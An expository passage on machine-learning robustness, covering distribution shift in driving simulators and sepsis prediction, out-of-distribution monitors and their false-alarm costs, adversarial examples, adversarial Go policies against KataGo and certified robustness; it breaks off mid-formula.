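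In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) measured how much general image features help a car to drive. They trained small networks to steer in a simulator on dry rural roads on summer days, with only cars around. They then changed the scene, season, weather, time of day or type of road user, up to three at a time. Some networks learned directly from the pixels, and others received features from an existing foundation model. The table gives success rates for three of the networks.

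| Input to the driving network | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 63% | 56% | 49% | 17 ms |
| Features from DINO | 86% | 82% | 85% | About 40 ms |
| Features from BLIP-2 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 2,355 ms |

The gain is large, but BLIP-2 is far too slow for driving. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 33 metres between decisions. The success rates are also less impressive than they look, because each test lasted less than seven seconds.

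Switching from day to night lowered performance by about 31% on average, as did switching from country to city, while moderate rain lowered it by only 7%. The effects did not add up when conditions changed together. Night and city together lowered performance by 29%, slightly less than either alone, perhaps because street lights help. Some combinations of a new season with night lowered it by more than 80%. A developer therefore cannot predict performance on snowy nights from separate tests on snow and on darkness. Training on data from one new condition sometimes improved performance in another. Adding night-time rural drives to the training data of the BLIP-2 version raised its success rate in daytime cities from 61% to 70%.

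*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolated the effect of a shift using 100 pairs of simulated routes. The routes in each pair shared a location and traffic, but one contained something new, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. Across seven driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the altered routes than on the ordinary ones. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, fell from 79% to 55%, so pretraining on images and text did not close the gap.

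Better perception would not have closed the gap either. One of the seven models, PlanT 2.0, received the exact positions of objects from the simulator, and its success rate still fell from 85% to 58%. Nearly all the altered routes were passable, since a hand-written program succeeded on 95% of them. That program had access to the simulator's data, and the team had extended it to handle the new situations. In one scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest learned models all failed, including one with lidar, which should detect a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

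The gap also appears in real recordings. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a model trained only on drives in Boston. Its planned paths had a collision rate of 0.01% in Boston, but 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. Buildings and vehicles look different in Singapore, which is covariate shift. Traffic also keeps to the left, so the correct path along a similar-looking road is different, which is concept shift. Letting the model adjust itself during use removed between 8% and 46% of the increase in collisions.

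### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Epic Systems supplies software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, and sells a model that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis. Such models are usually judged by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its first version. University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis.

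Different patients explain only part of this gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded warnings that came after clinicians had acted. The correct labels therefore changed along with the hospital. The choice of definition can greatly affect a model's score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports scores of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for the same model under three definitions.

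Michigan was not an isolated case. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined studies covering 922,754 cases and found 0.65 for the first version. The mix of patients also seems to matter. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reported worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. But a model can still perform well outside the health system where it was developed. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke University, achieved 0.91 to 0.96 in another health system's emergency departments.

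Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. All four systems had tuned the model before using it, so the study does not show how well it would work in a hospital that had not tuned it.

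Even after tuning, the model behaved differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a risk score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. At the settings that caught 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered an alarm did not have sepsis.

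## Recognising unfamiliar inputs during operation

A car that meets a bear on the road has to react within seconds, long before it has enough samples to detect a distribution shift. Developers can add a monitor that scores how unfamiliar each input looks and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

An input can differ in several ways from those the developers prepared for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates these ways with a traffic-sign reader for European cars. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which covers finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft, describes three types of monitor that roughly correspond to them.

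| Where the input lies | Example | What the monitor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the operational design domain | A Chinese traffic sign | Whether the stated operating conditions hold |
| Inside the domain but outside the training data | A rare sign that appears in only a few training images | How far the input differs from the training data |
| Inside both, but the model mishandles it | A sign in the training data that the model failed to learn | The model's internal values and outputs, for traces of an error |

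Checking the operating domain can be fairly simple when sensors measure the conditions directly. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets limits on visibility in metres, light in lux and speed in km/h for an automated valet-parking system. A monitor compares measurements with these limits and updates a confidence score. It would not detect a bear on a clear day, because every measurement would be within its limits.

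### What a monitor can measure

The cheapest score is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top answer. A classifier computes this from one raw output per class, $f_c(x)$, and only the differences between the outputs matter. With two classes, raw outputs of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do outputs of 5 and 0. The energy score,

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_c e^{f_c(x)},$$

also depends on how large the outputs are. It is about −10 in the first case and −5 in the second, and a higher energy counts as less familiar.

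Other scores use features, the values in a network's later layers. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to their usual spread. A deviation of 2 counts as one unit for a feature with a standard deviation of 2, but four units for one with a standard deviation of 0.5. Density estimation fits a set of bell curves to the training features and scores a new image by the combined height of the curves at the point given by its features.

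A developer can also train several models and measure how much they disagree. If $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then for $M$ models with predictions $p_m$ and average prediction $\bar p$,

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+\text{disagreement}.$$

Suppose two models each give a 50% chance that a shape is a pedestrian. Their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it from the uncertainty within each model's prediction. If one model gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is the same, but the whole bit comes from disagreement between the models. Such disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

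### From an image to an action

Schmidt and colleagues use the following method to find covariate corner cases, in which the whole image looks unfamiliar.

1. The encoder, the first part of the perception model, turns the image into a stack of grids of numbers. Averaging each grid gives a list $Z'$ with one number per grid.
2. Before the car enters service, the developer stores this list for every training image.
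3. In operation, the monitor finds the 50th-closest stored list, $Z_{(50)}$, and computes the score $s=-\lVert Z'-Z_{(50)}\rVert^2$. If it used the closest list, a single odd training image could make similar images look familiar.
4. The monitor compares $s$ with a threshold. Suppose 95% of a set of ordinary images score above −4. With the threshold at −4, the monitor accepts an image that scores −2 and flags one that scores −9.
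5. The car responds to the flag, for example by slowing down or asking a remote operator for help. The method itself stops at the flag, so the manufacturer has to choose the response.

Setting the threshold on familiar images limits false alarms but not misses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that guaranteeing detection would require either examples of failures or assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs. The limit on false alarms can also fail. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a detector calibrated on training data raised 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended, which would turn a planned 5% rate into almost 10%.

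### Detecting foreign roads, fog and lost cargo

Schmidt and colleagues trained U3HS, a segmentation network that assigns a class to every pixel, on Cityscapes and tested whether a monitor could recognise images from outside that dataset. The table compares the nearest-neighbour method with the network's average uncertainty over all pixels. The error rate is the share of familiar or unfamiliar images that the monitor misclassifies when it classifies 95% of the other group correctly.

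| Test images | Distance: AUROC | Distance: error rate | Average uncertainty: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.295 |
| Indian roads | 0.998 | 0.9% | 0.095 |
| Cityscapes with rain | 0.989 | 5.4% | 0.446 |
| Cityscapes with fog | 0.851 | 62.0% | 0.502 |

Average uncertainty was mostly worse than chance at recognising unfamiliar images. The network was usually less uncertain on Indian roads than on roads like those in its training data. A developer could reverse a score that is consistently lower for unfamiliar images, but would need some of those images to discover the pattern.

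The near-perfect results for distance may partly reflect the choice of test images. The pictures of Indian roads were taken with different cameras as well as in a different country, so the detector may be recognising the camera. The foggy Cityscapes images are the original photographs with artificial fog added, so only the fog differs.

To study combined corner cases, the team also added artificial fog to Lost and Found, a set of street scenes with small obstacles on the road. They used a density estimate to detect the fog, and U3HS and a second network, Prior2Former, to detect the obstacles. Average precision is higher when a network ranks obstacle pixels above other pixels.

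| Fog | Approximate visibility | Fog detection, Cityscapes (AUROC) | Fog detection, Lost and Found (AUROC) | Obstacles, U3HS (average precision) | Obstacles, Prior2Former (average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 55.8% | 66.6% |
| Light | 600 m | 0.678 | 0.605 | 51.7% | 67.6% |
| Medium | 300 m | 0.872 | 0.703 | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| Dense | 150 m | 0.985 | 0.882 | 50.1% | 69.6% |

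Schmidt and colleagues argue that failing to detect light fog matters less because light fog hardly affects the perception model. On Cityscapes, Prior2Former's segmentation score was 75.8% in light fog and 68.5% in dense fog. But the obstacle results partly contradict this. When set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, U3HS wrongly flagged 26% of the other pixels in clear air and 45% in light fog, the highest rate at any fog level. The fog detector was little better than chance on those light-fog images.

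### The base-rate problem

As with the sepsis alarm, the rarer the target, the larger the share of false alarms. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary frames. A million frames contain 100 unfamiliar ones, which produce 95 true alarms, and 999,900 ordinary ones, which produce about 50,000 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is true is

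$$\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.05\times 0.9999}\approx 0.19\%.$$

At ten frames per second, the car would raise a false alarm every two seconds. For even half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary frame in 10,000. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar frames are.

The rarity of unfamiliar inputs also harms detectors that keep learning during operation. Some add the most unusual inputs in each batch to a store of "unfamiliar" examples. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that when a batch contains only ordinary inputs, such a detector stores some of them as unfamiliar and then treats similar inputs the same way.

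### Combining frames

An unfamiliar object usually stays in view for more than one frame, so a monitor can wait for repeated evidence. Suppose the 100 unfamiliar frames come from ten encounters, each filling a block of ten frames, and the monitor raises an alarm only if it flags at least six frames in a block. If errors were independent, it would almost certainly catch all ten encounters and would raise an average of about 0.3 false alarms in the million frames.

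But consecutive frames often share the same error, as with the aircraft's images of a "No Entry" sign. If a reflection or an odd billboard triggers the detector throughout 1% of the blocks, about 1,000 false alarms remain. *TRIM* (2026) tested a monitor for 3D object detection at a setting that caught 95% of the target cases. The false-alarm rate fell from 82.6% with one frame to 77.4% with eight.

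A common way to accumulate evidence is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k).$$

Here $z_t$ is the standardised score of frame $t$, $k$ is an allowance for normal variation, and the monitor raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. With $k=1$ and $h=5$, frames that score 0 leave the sum at zero, while frames that score 3 trigger an alarm on the third frame. A single false score of 50 would keep the sum above the threshold for more than 40 further frames, even if they all scored 0. *CUSP* (2026) reports this problem in off-road driving, where a few large false outputs used up much of the false-alarm budget. CUSUM still detected more hazards than the alternatives tested, including a plain sliding sum.

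Waiting for evidence also delays detection. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), three versions of CUSUM took 3, 5 and 8 samples to detect a change. At ten samples per second and 50 km/h, a car would travel about 4 metres during the shortest delay and 11 metres during the longest. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) shortened the delay without raising the false-alarm rate by using a separate threshold for each driving mode.

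### What a false alarm costs

In the example with 50,000 false alarms, acting on every alarm does more good than harm only if the benefit of a true alarm is more than about 526 times the harm of a false one. Easing off the accelerator might meet this condition, but emergency braking on a motorway would not. If the car only saves the flagged frames for engineers to examine, the detector is quite useful, because they find 95% of the unfamiliar frames by examining 5% of all frames.

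Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this trade-off for simulated robot arms. They restored the simulator to points before a failure and replayed the task with different responses. Their general condition for acting on alarms is that the false-alarm rate must stay below

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{S}{K},$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $S$ is the average saving per failing attempt, counting zero for failures the monitor misses, and $K$ is the cost of interrupting a good attempt. When the response was to stop and start again, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. Real monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on conventional detection and timing measures, but in 15 comparisons none was better than never intervening.

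The available response also mattered. In one set of 66 failures, 14 contained a point from which continuing had a good chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused and backed away before trying again, raised the number to 34. In other conditions, the script reduced the chance of recovery. A failure in these tasks only wastes time, unlike in driving, where a monitor that prevents deaths could justify many more false alarms.

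### Whether detection can be learned

The monitors described so far learn mainly from familiar data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this can work. They call detection learnable for a given family of paired familiar and unfamiliar distributions if an algorithm, given enough familiar data, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on every pair. They proved that no algorithm can do this if the family includes all pairs.

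One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose hazy images make up 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, flagging haze causes errors on 9.9% of inputs and accepting it causes errors on 0.5%, so the monitor should accept it. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, flagging haze causes errors on 5% and accepting it causes errors on 25%, so the monitor should flag it. Familiar data contain no information about how common unfamiliar inputs are. A later extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), also proved impossibility results for the AUROC, which does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

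Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, because any finite training set leaves gaps and developers cannot tell from the data whether a gap contains rare familiar inputs or unfamiliar ones. But Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ in both content and style. They concluded that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

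Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, gave a more optimistic answer. They confirmed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even under a weaker definition of learning in which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. But detection becomes learnable if the two kinds of input are more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. The monitor can then accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow. This resembles Schmidt's nearest-neighbour method, but the guarantee holds only if this gap exists in the space where the monitor measures distance.

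### What the scores leave out

A network's features may not separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, researchers at New York University and Capital One trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because training had never required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

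The team argues that confidence also measures the wrong thing, because it reflects doubt about which known label applies rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. A model can have low confidence on a familiar image that shows several objects, and high confidence on an unfamiliar object that resembles a known class. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence and similar scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models trained on ImageNet.

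The usual remedies helped only partly. Disagreement among models, used as a sign of unfamiliar input, shrinks as they are trained on more familiar data, even though unfamiliar objects are no less likely to appear. Training a model to be uncertain on sample outliers improved detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known objects in changed conditions. A model given cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else" recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice. Pre-training on more data generally improved detection, but on a hard benchmark no method could reduce the error to 5%, even using features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data.

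Some poor results in this field come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the training classes as unfamiliar, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. However, that was a different set of tests, and the paper presents its finding as complementary to the conceptual criticism.

Another reply is that monitors should look for errors instead of unfamiliarity. A car may handle a hazy scene correctly and miss a pedestrian in an ordinary one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) showed experimentally that very good OOD detection scores can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by these scores does not identify the one that catches the most errors. Judging monitors by the errors they catch better reflects what safety requires, but the result still depends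 on which errors occur in the test data.

How well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs also depends on how developers trained the model it monitors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of the same network. As the versions became more accurate, average detection first improved and then got worse. An update that makes a perception model more accurate could therefore weaken its monitor, so developers need to retest the two together.

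### Abstaining or recovering

The standard response to an alarm is to abstain and leave the decision to a person or a fallback system. Lin and Lee (2025) object in *Monitor and Recover* that this "detect and abstain" approach interrupts systems that would have handled the input. In hospitals, monitors that raise alarms too readily cause alarm fatigue, which endangers patients. Abstaining can also leave a system idle when it needs to act, if no person is available to take over.

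Even when staff are available to help, many vehicles may need them at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes sent staff requests for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but a spike in these requests caused a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that Koopman saw this as an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

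Lin and Lee propose to "monitor and recover" instead. One of their example systems predicts the vehicle's path, calculates a range for its future safety margin, and raises an alarm if the range includes a violation. An unfamiliar scene alone doesn't trigger the alarm. In simulated driving, the system caught most violations even under distribution shift, but it is not yet efficient enough to run in real time. If the perception model misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on that model's output will calculate the wrong margin.

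In their other example, a learned controller tries to repair the input by applying a sequence of changes, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, to bring the image closer to the training data. This restored part of an image classifier's accuracy in changed weather and on corrupted images. It would not help with a bear if the model has no class for bears, because the model could not give the correct answer even for a perfectly clear image. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, therefore advise that the response to a new kind of object should not depend on a better prediction from the model. A car could instead brake for any solid object in its lane, even one it cannot identify.

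## What adversarial examples show about gaps in coverage

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a model might classify an altered photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, even though a driver can't tell it from the original. Adversarial examples can therefore look ordinary to people, unlike corner cases such as fog, bears and fallen trees.

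Definitions of a corner case differ on whether they cover adversarial examples. The definition based on small changes already counts the original photograph, because a small change to it produces a wrong answer. The low-probability definition gives no clear answer, because the exact altered image is improbable but looks ordinary. No list of corner cases would include the altered image, because no one could film it.

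Unlike a tree falling across a road, the exact pattern of pixel changes that fools a model will almost never arise by chance. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that a model can have a low ordinary error rate and still have adversarial examples, as long as their total probability is tiny. An error-free test on collected images therefore can't rule them out. Kuwajima and colleagues concluded in 2018 that developers have to generate altered versions of each test image and find the largest change that the model withstands.

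The usual measure is the robust error,

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\exists\, x'\in B(x): f(x')\neq y\bigr],$$

where $B(x)$ contains every permitted alteration of the image $x$. An image counts as an error if even one of these alterations fools the model. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 47% when an attacker could change each one slightly. They had already used adversarial training, in which the algorithm searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the model on the result.

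### From random noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as one should expect, given how often models fail on noisy images.

Treat an image with $n$ pixel values as a point in $n$-dimensional space, and suppose that a flat boundary at distance $d$ separates it from the wrong answers. Now add independent random noise $\delta_i$ to each pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. If $w$ is the direction of the boundary, scaled to length 1, that part is $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, and its variance is $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2=\sigma^2$. The error rate under noise is therefore

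$$\mu=\mathbb{P}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\delta_i>d\Bigr)=\Phi(-d/\sigma)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23.

The number of pixels does not appear in this formula, but the typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt n$, which grows with it.

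| Input | Values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 image, 32 × 32 in colour | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| Photograph, 224 × 224 in colour | 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 |

The noise added to the photograph is about 167 times as long as the shortest change that causes an error, which has a length of 0.23. Random noise is spread over 150,528 directions, so the part pointing towards or away from the boundary typically has a length of only about 0.1. An attacker who knows the right direction can put the whole change there. Spread evenly over the photograph, a change of length 0.23 alters each value by 0.0006, which is less than the brightness steps of about 0.004 in ordinary image files.

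Lowering a model's error rate under noise does surprisingly little to move the nearest error farther away. Even if the model made an error on only one in a billion noisy copies of an input, the nearest error would be just 0.60 from that input. A model could therefore pass almost every random test and still fail on a tiny, well-chosen change.

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the nearest errors they could find in several image classifiers. Most results were close to the prediction. In one example, the model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at only 0.024, so the formula gives a rough estimate of the distance, not a safe minimum.

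The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far noisy images can be from an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. If a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat, and even then they are far away only if errors under noise are extremely rare. Ford and colleagues found this hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 model trained on noisy images reached 99.9% accuracy on its training data but 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

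### Fragile features and missing data

The geometry explains how close the errors are but not why models learn boundaries that leave them there. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced them to patterns in the data that predict the label but break easily. For two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change:

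$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Ordinary training rewards features only for helping to predict the label. For that purpose, a faint texture that correlates with cats is as good as a pair of ears, even if an imperceptible change to the image can erase the texture.

To test this, the team altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a model assigned it to another class, then gave it that class as its label. A picture that was plainly a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. When the team had chosen the new classes at random, the new model was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. When they instead gave all the pictures in a class the same new label, such as "cat" for every dog, accuracy was still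 43.7%, even though the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The slight alterations must therefore have contained real information about the new classes.

If this is right, collecting more images of the same kind will not remove the weakness, because the fragile patterns are just as predictive in the new images.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that this explanation is incomplete. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether an image altered to fool one network also changed the answers of four others that differed only in their random starting values. When the alterations were very small, a sizeable share of the successful examples barely affected the other networks. The researchers call these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular network. When they deliberately produced such examples and then flipped,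 cropped or slightly rotated them, the attacked network returned to the right answer about 86% of the time. With larger adversarial alterations, most examples used fragile features that the networks shared.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Ilyas's team had filtered fragile features out of the training images. Ordinary training on the filtered images gave a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, apparently because fragile features remained in the filtered images.

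Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues offered another explanation, a shortage of data. They studied two classes whose examples scatter around opposite points in $d$ dimensions. In their setting, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an error of at most 1%. Resisting a fixed small change $\varepsilon$ to every coordinate takes a number of examples that grows roughly as

$$n\sim\varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

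A classifier learned from one example has a small mistake in each of its $d$ weights. On a random input these mistakes mostly cancel, but an attacker can adjust every coordinate so that they add up. Averaging over more examples makes the mistakes smaller. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, up to a logarithmic factor, but only in this simple model. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, $\sqrt d$ is about 388.

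The CIFAR-10 result fits this account, since the adversarially trained model resisted nearly all attacks on its training images but fewer than half of those on new images. The extra data may not all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, note that checking whether a model's answer stays the same under small changes to its input requires no label, and they improved robustness using unlabelled images. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for similar simple models that more data can at first widen the gap in error between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers.

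### Superhuman Go programs in unfamiliar positions

In the board game Go, an attacker can only make legal moves and cannot alter the input imperceptibly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest public Go program. This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but amateurs could beat it.

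The adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and its developer, David Wu, estimated that large rings of this kind matter in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand. This is a typical coverage gap, in which a legal situation was too rare in the training data. A search found the gap after years of use by professionals had not. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, so more computation during play did not close the gap. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

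KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The figures are based on different amounts of search.

| Defence | Games lost to the original adversary | Games lost to a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training from ring positions | 0% | 92% |
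| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | A few per cent at most | 90% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

Most of the new adversaries still used rings, with changes in size and shape that a person would hardly notice. Training the adversary that won 92% of games took only 8% as much computation as the defence. The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the strongest new adversary won only 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work.

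Cars do not usually face an adversary searching for their weaknesses, so these win rates are not an estimate of how often a car would fail. They do show that a model trained on added examples from a coverage gap can learn those examples without learning the general rule.

### Whether the robustness carries over to fog

Adversarial training seems to only partly prepare models for conditions that developers have not recorded. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on noisy images both raised average accuracy across a set of artificial corruptions, with adversarial training helping more against blur. But both made models less accurate in fog and at low contrast. On the most severe contrast change, an ordinary model was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate.

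Robustness to noise could also be very narrow. A model trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on heavily noisy photographs but only 10% accurate on copies of the same photographs saved in a compressed format, although a person could barely tell the two versions apart.

A good score against adversarial examples does not remove the need to test in natural conditions such as real fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020) found that, after accounting for differences in ordinary accuracy, robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. The special training methods it tested often had no effect on robustness to natural shifts, and only training on more diverse data helped with several of them. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) still treated the two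 kinds of robustness as separate.

### Attacks on traffic-sign recognition in production cars

Researchers have printed stickers that stop a model from recognising a real traffic sign, but they have mostly tested them on academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested three such attacks on four recent car models from leading brands. The team tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. Twenty-eight never worked, and two worked every time, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tried the attacks on models they were not designed for.

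One likely reason is that three of the four cars remembered signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they still responded to it a minute after the team had hidden it, and forgot it only after driving past. Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, and a sticker has a 90% probability of hiding the sign each time. A car that remembers signs will miss this one only if the sticker works every time, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. Memory also makes the car more likely to register a false sign. If the model has a 10% probability of wrongly detecting one at each of the 20 moments, the car will register it with a probability of 88%.

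However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The tests also took place on sunny afternoons at 5 miles per hour.

### What a certified radius guarantees

A certificate rules out every attack on a model up to a stated size. A failed attack does not prove that the model is safe, because a better attack might succeed. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) defines the robust radius as the largest distance around an input within which the model's answer stays the same. Calculating this radius exactly is impractical for large networks, so researchers prove a lower bound, called the certified radius.

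The method that works for large networks is randomised smoothing, developed in its current form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noisy copies receive that answer with probability $p_A$, above one half, no change shorter than

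$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

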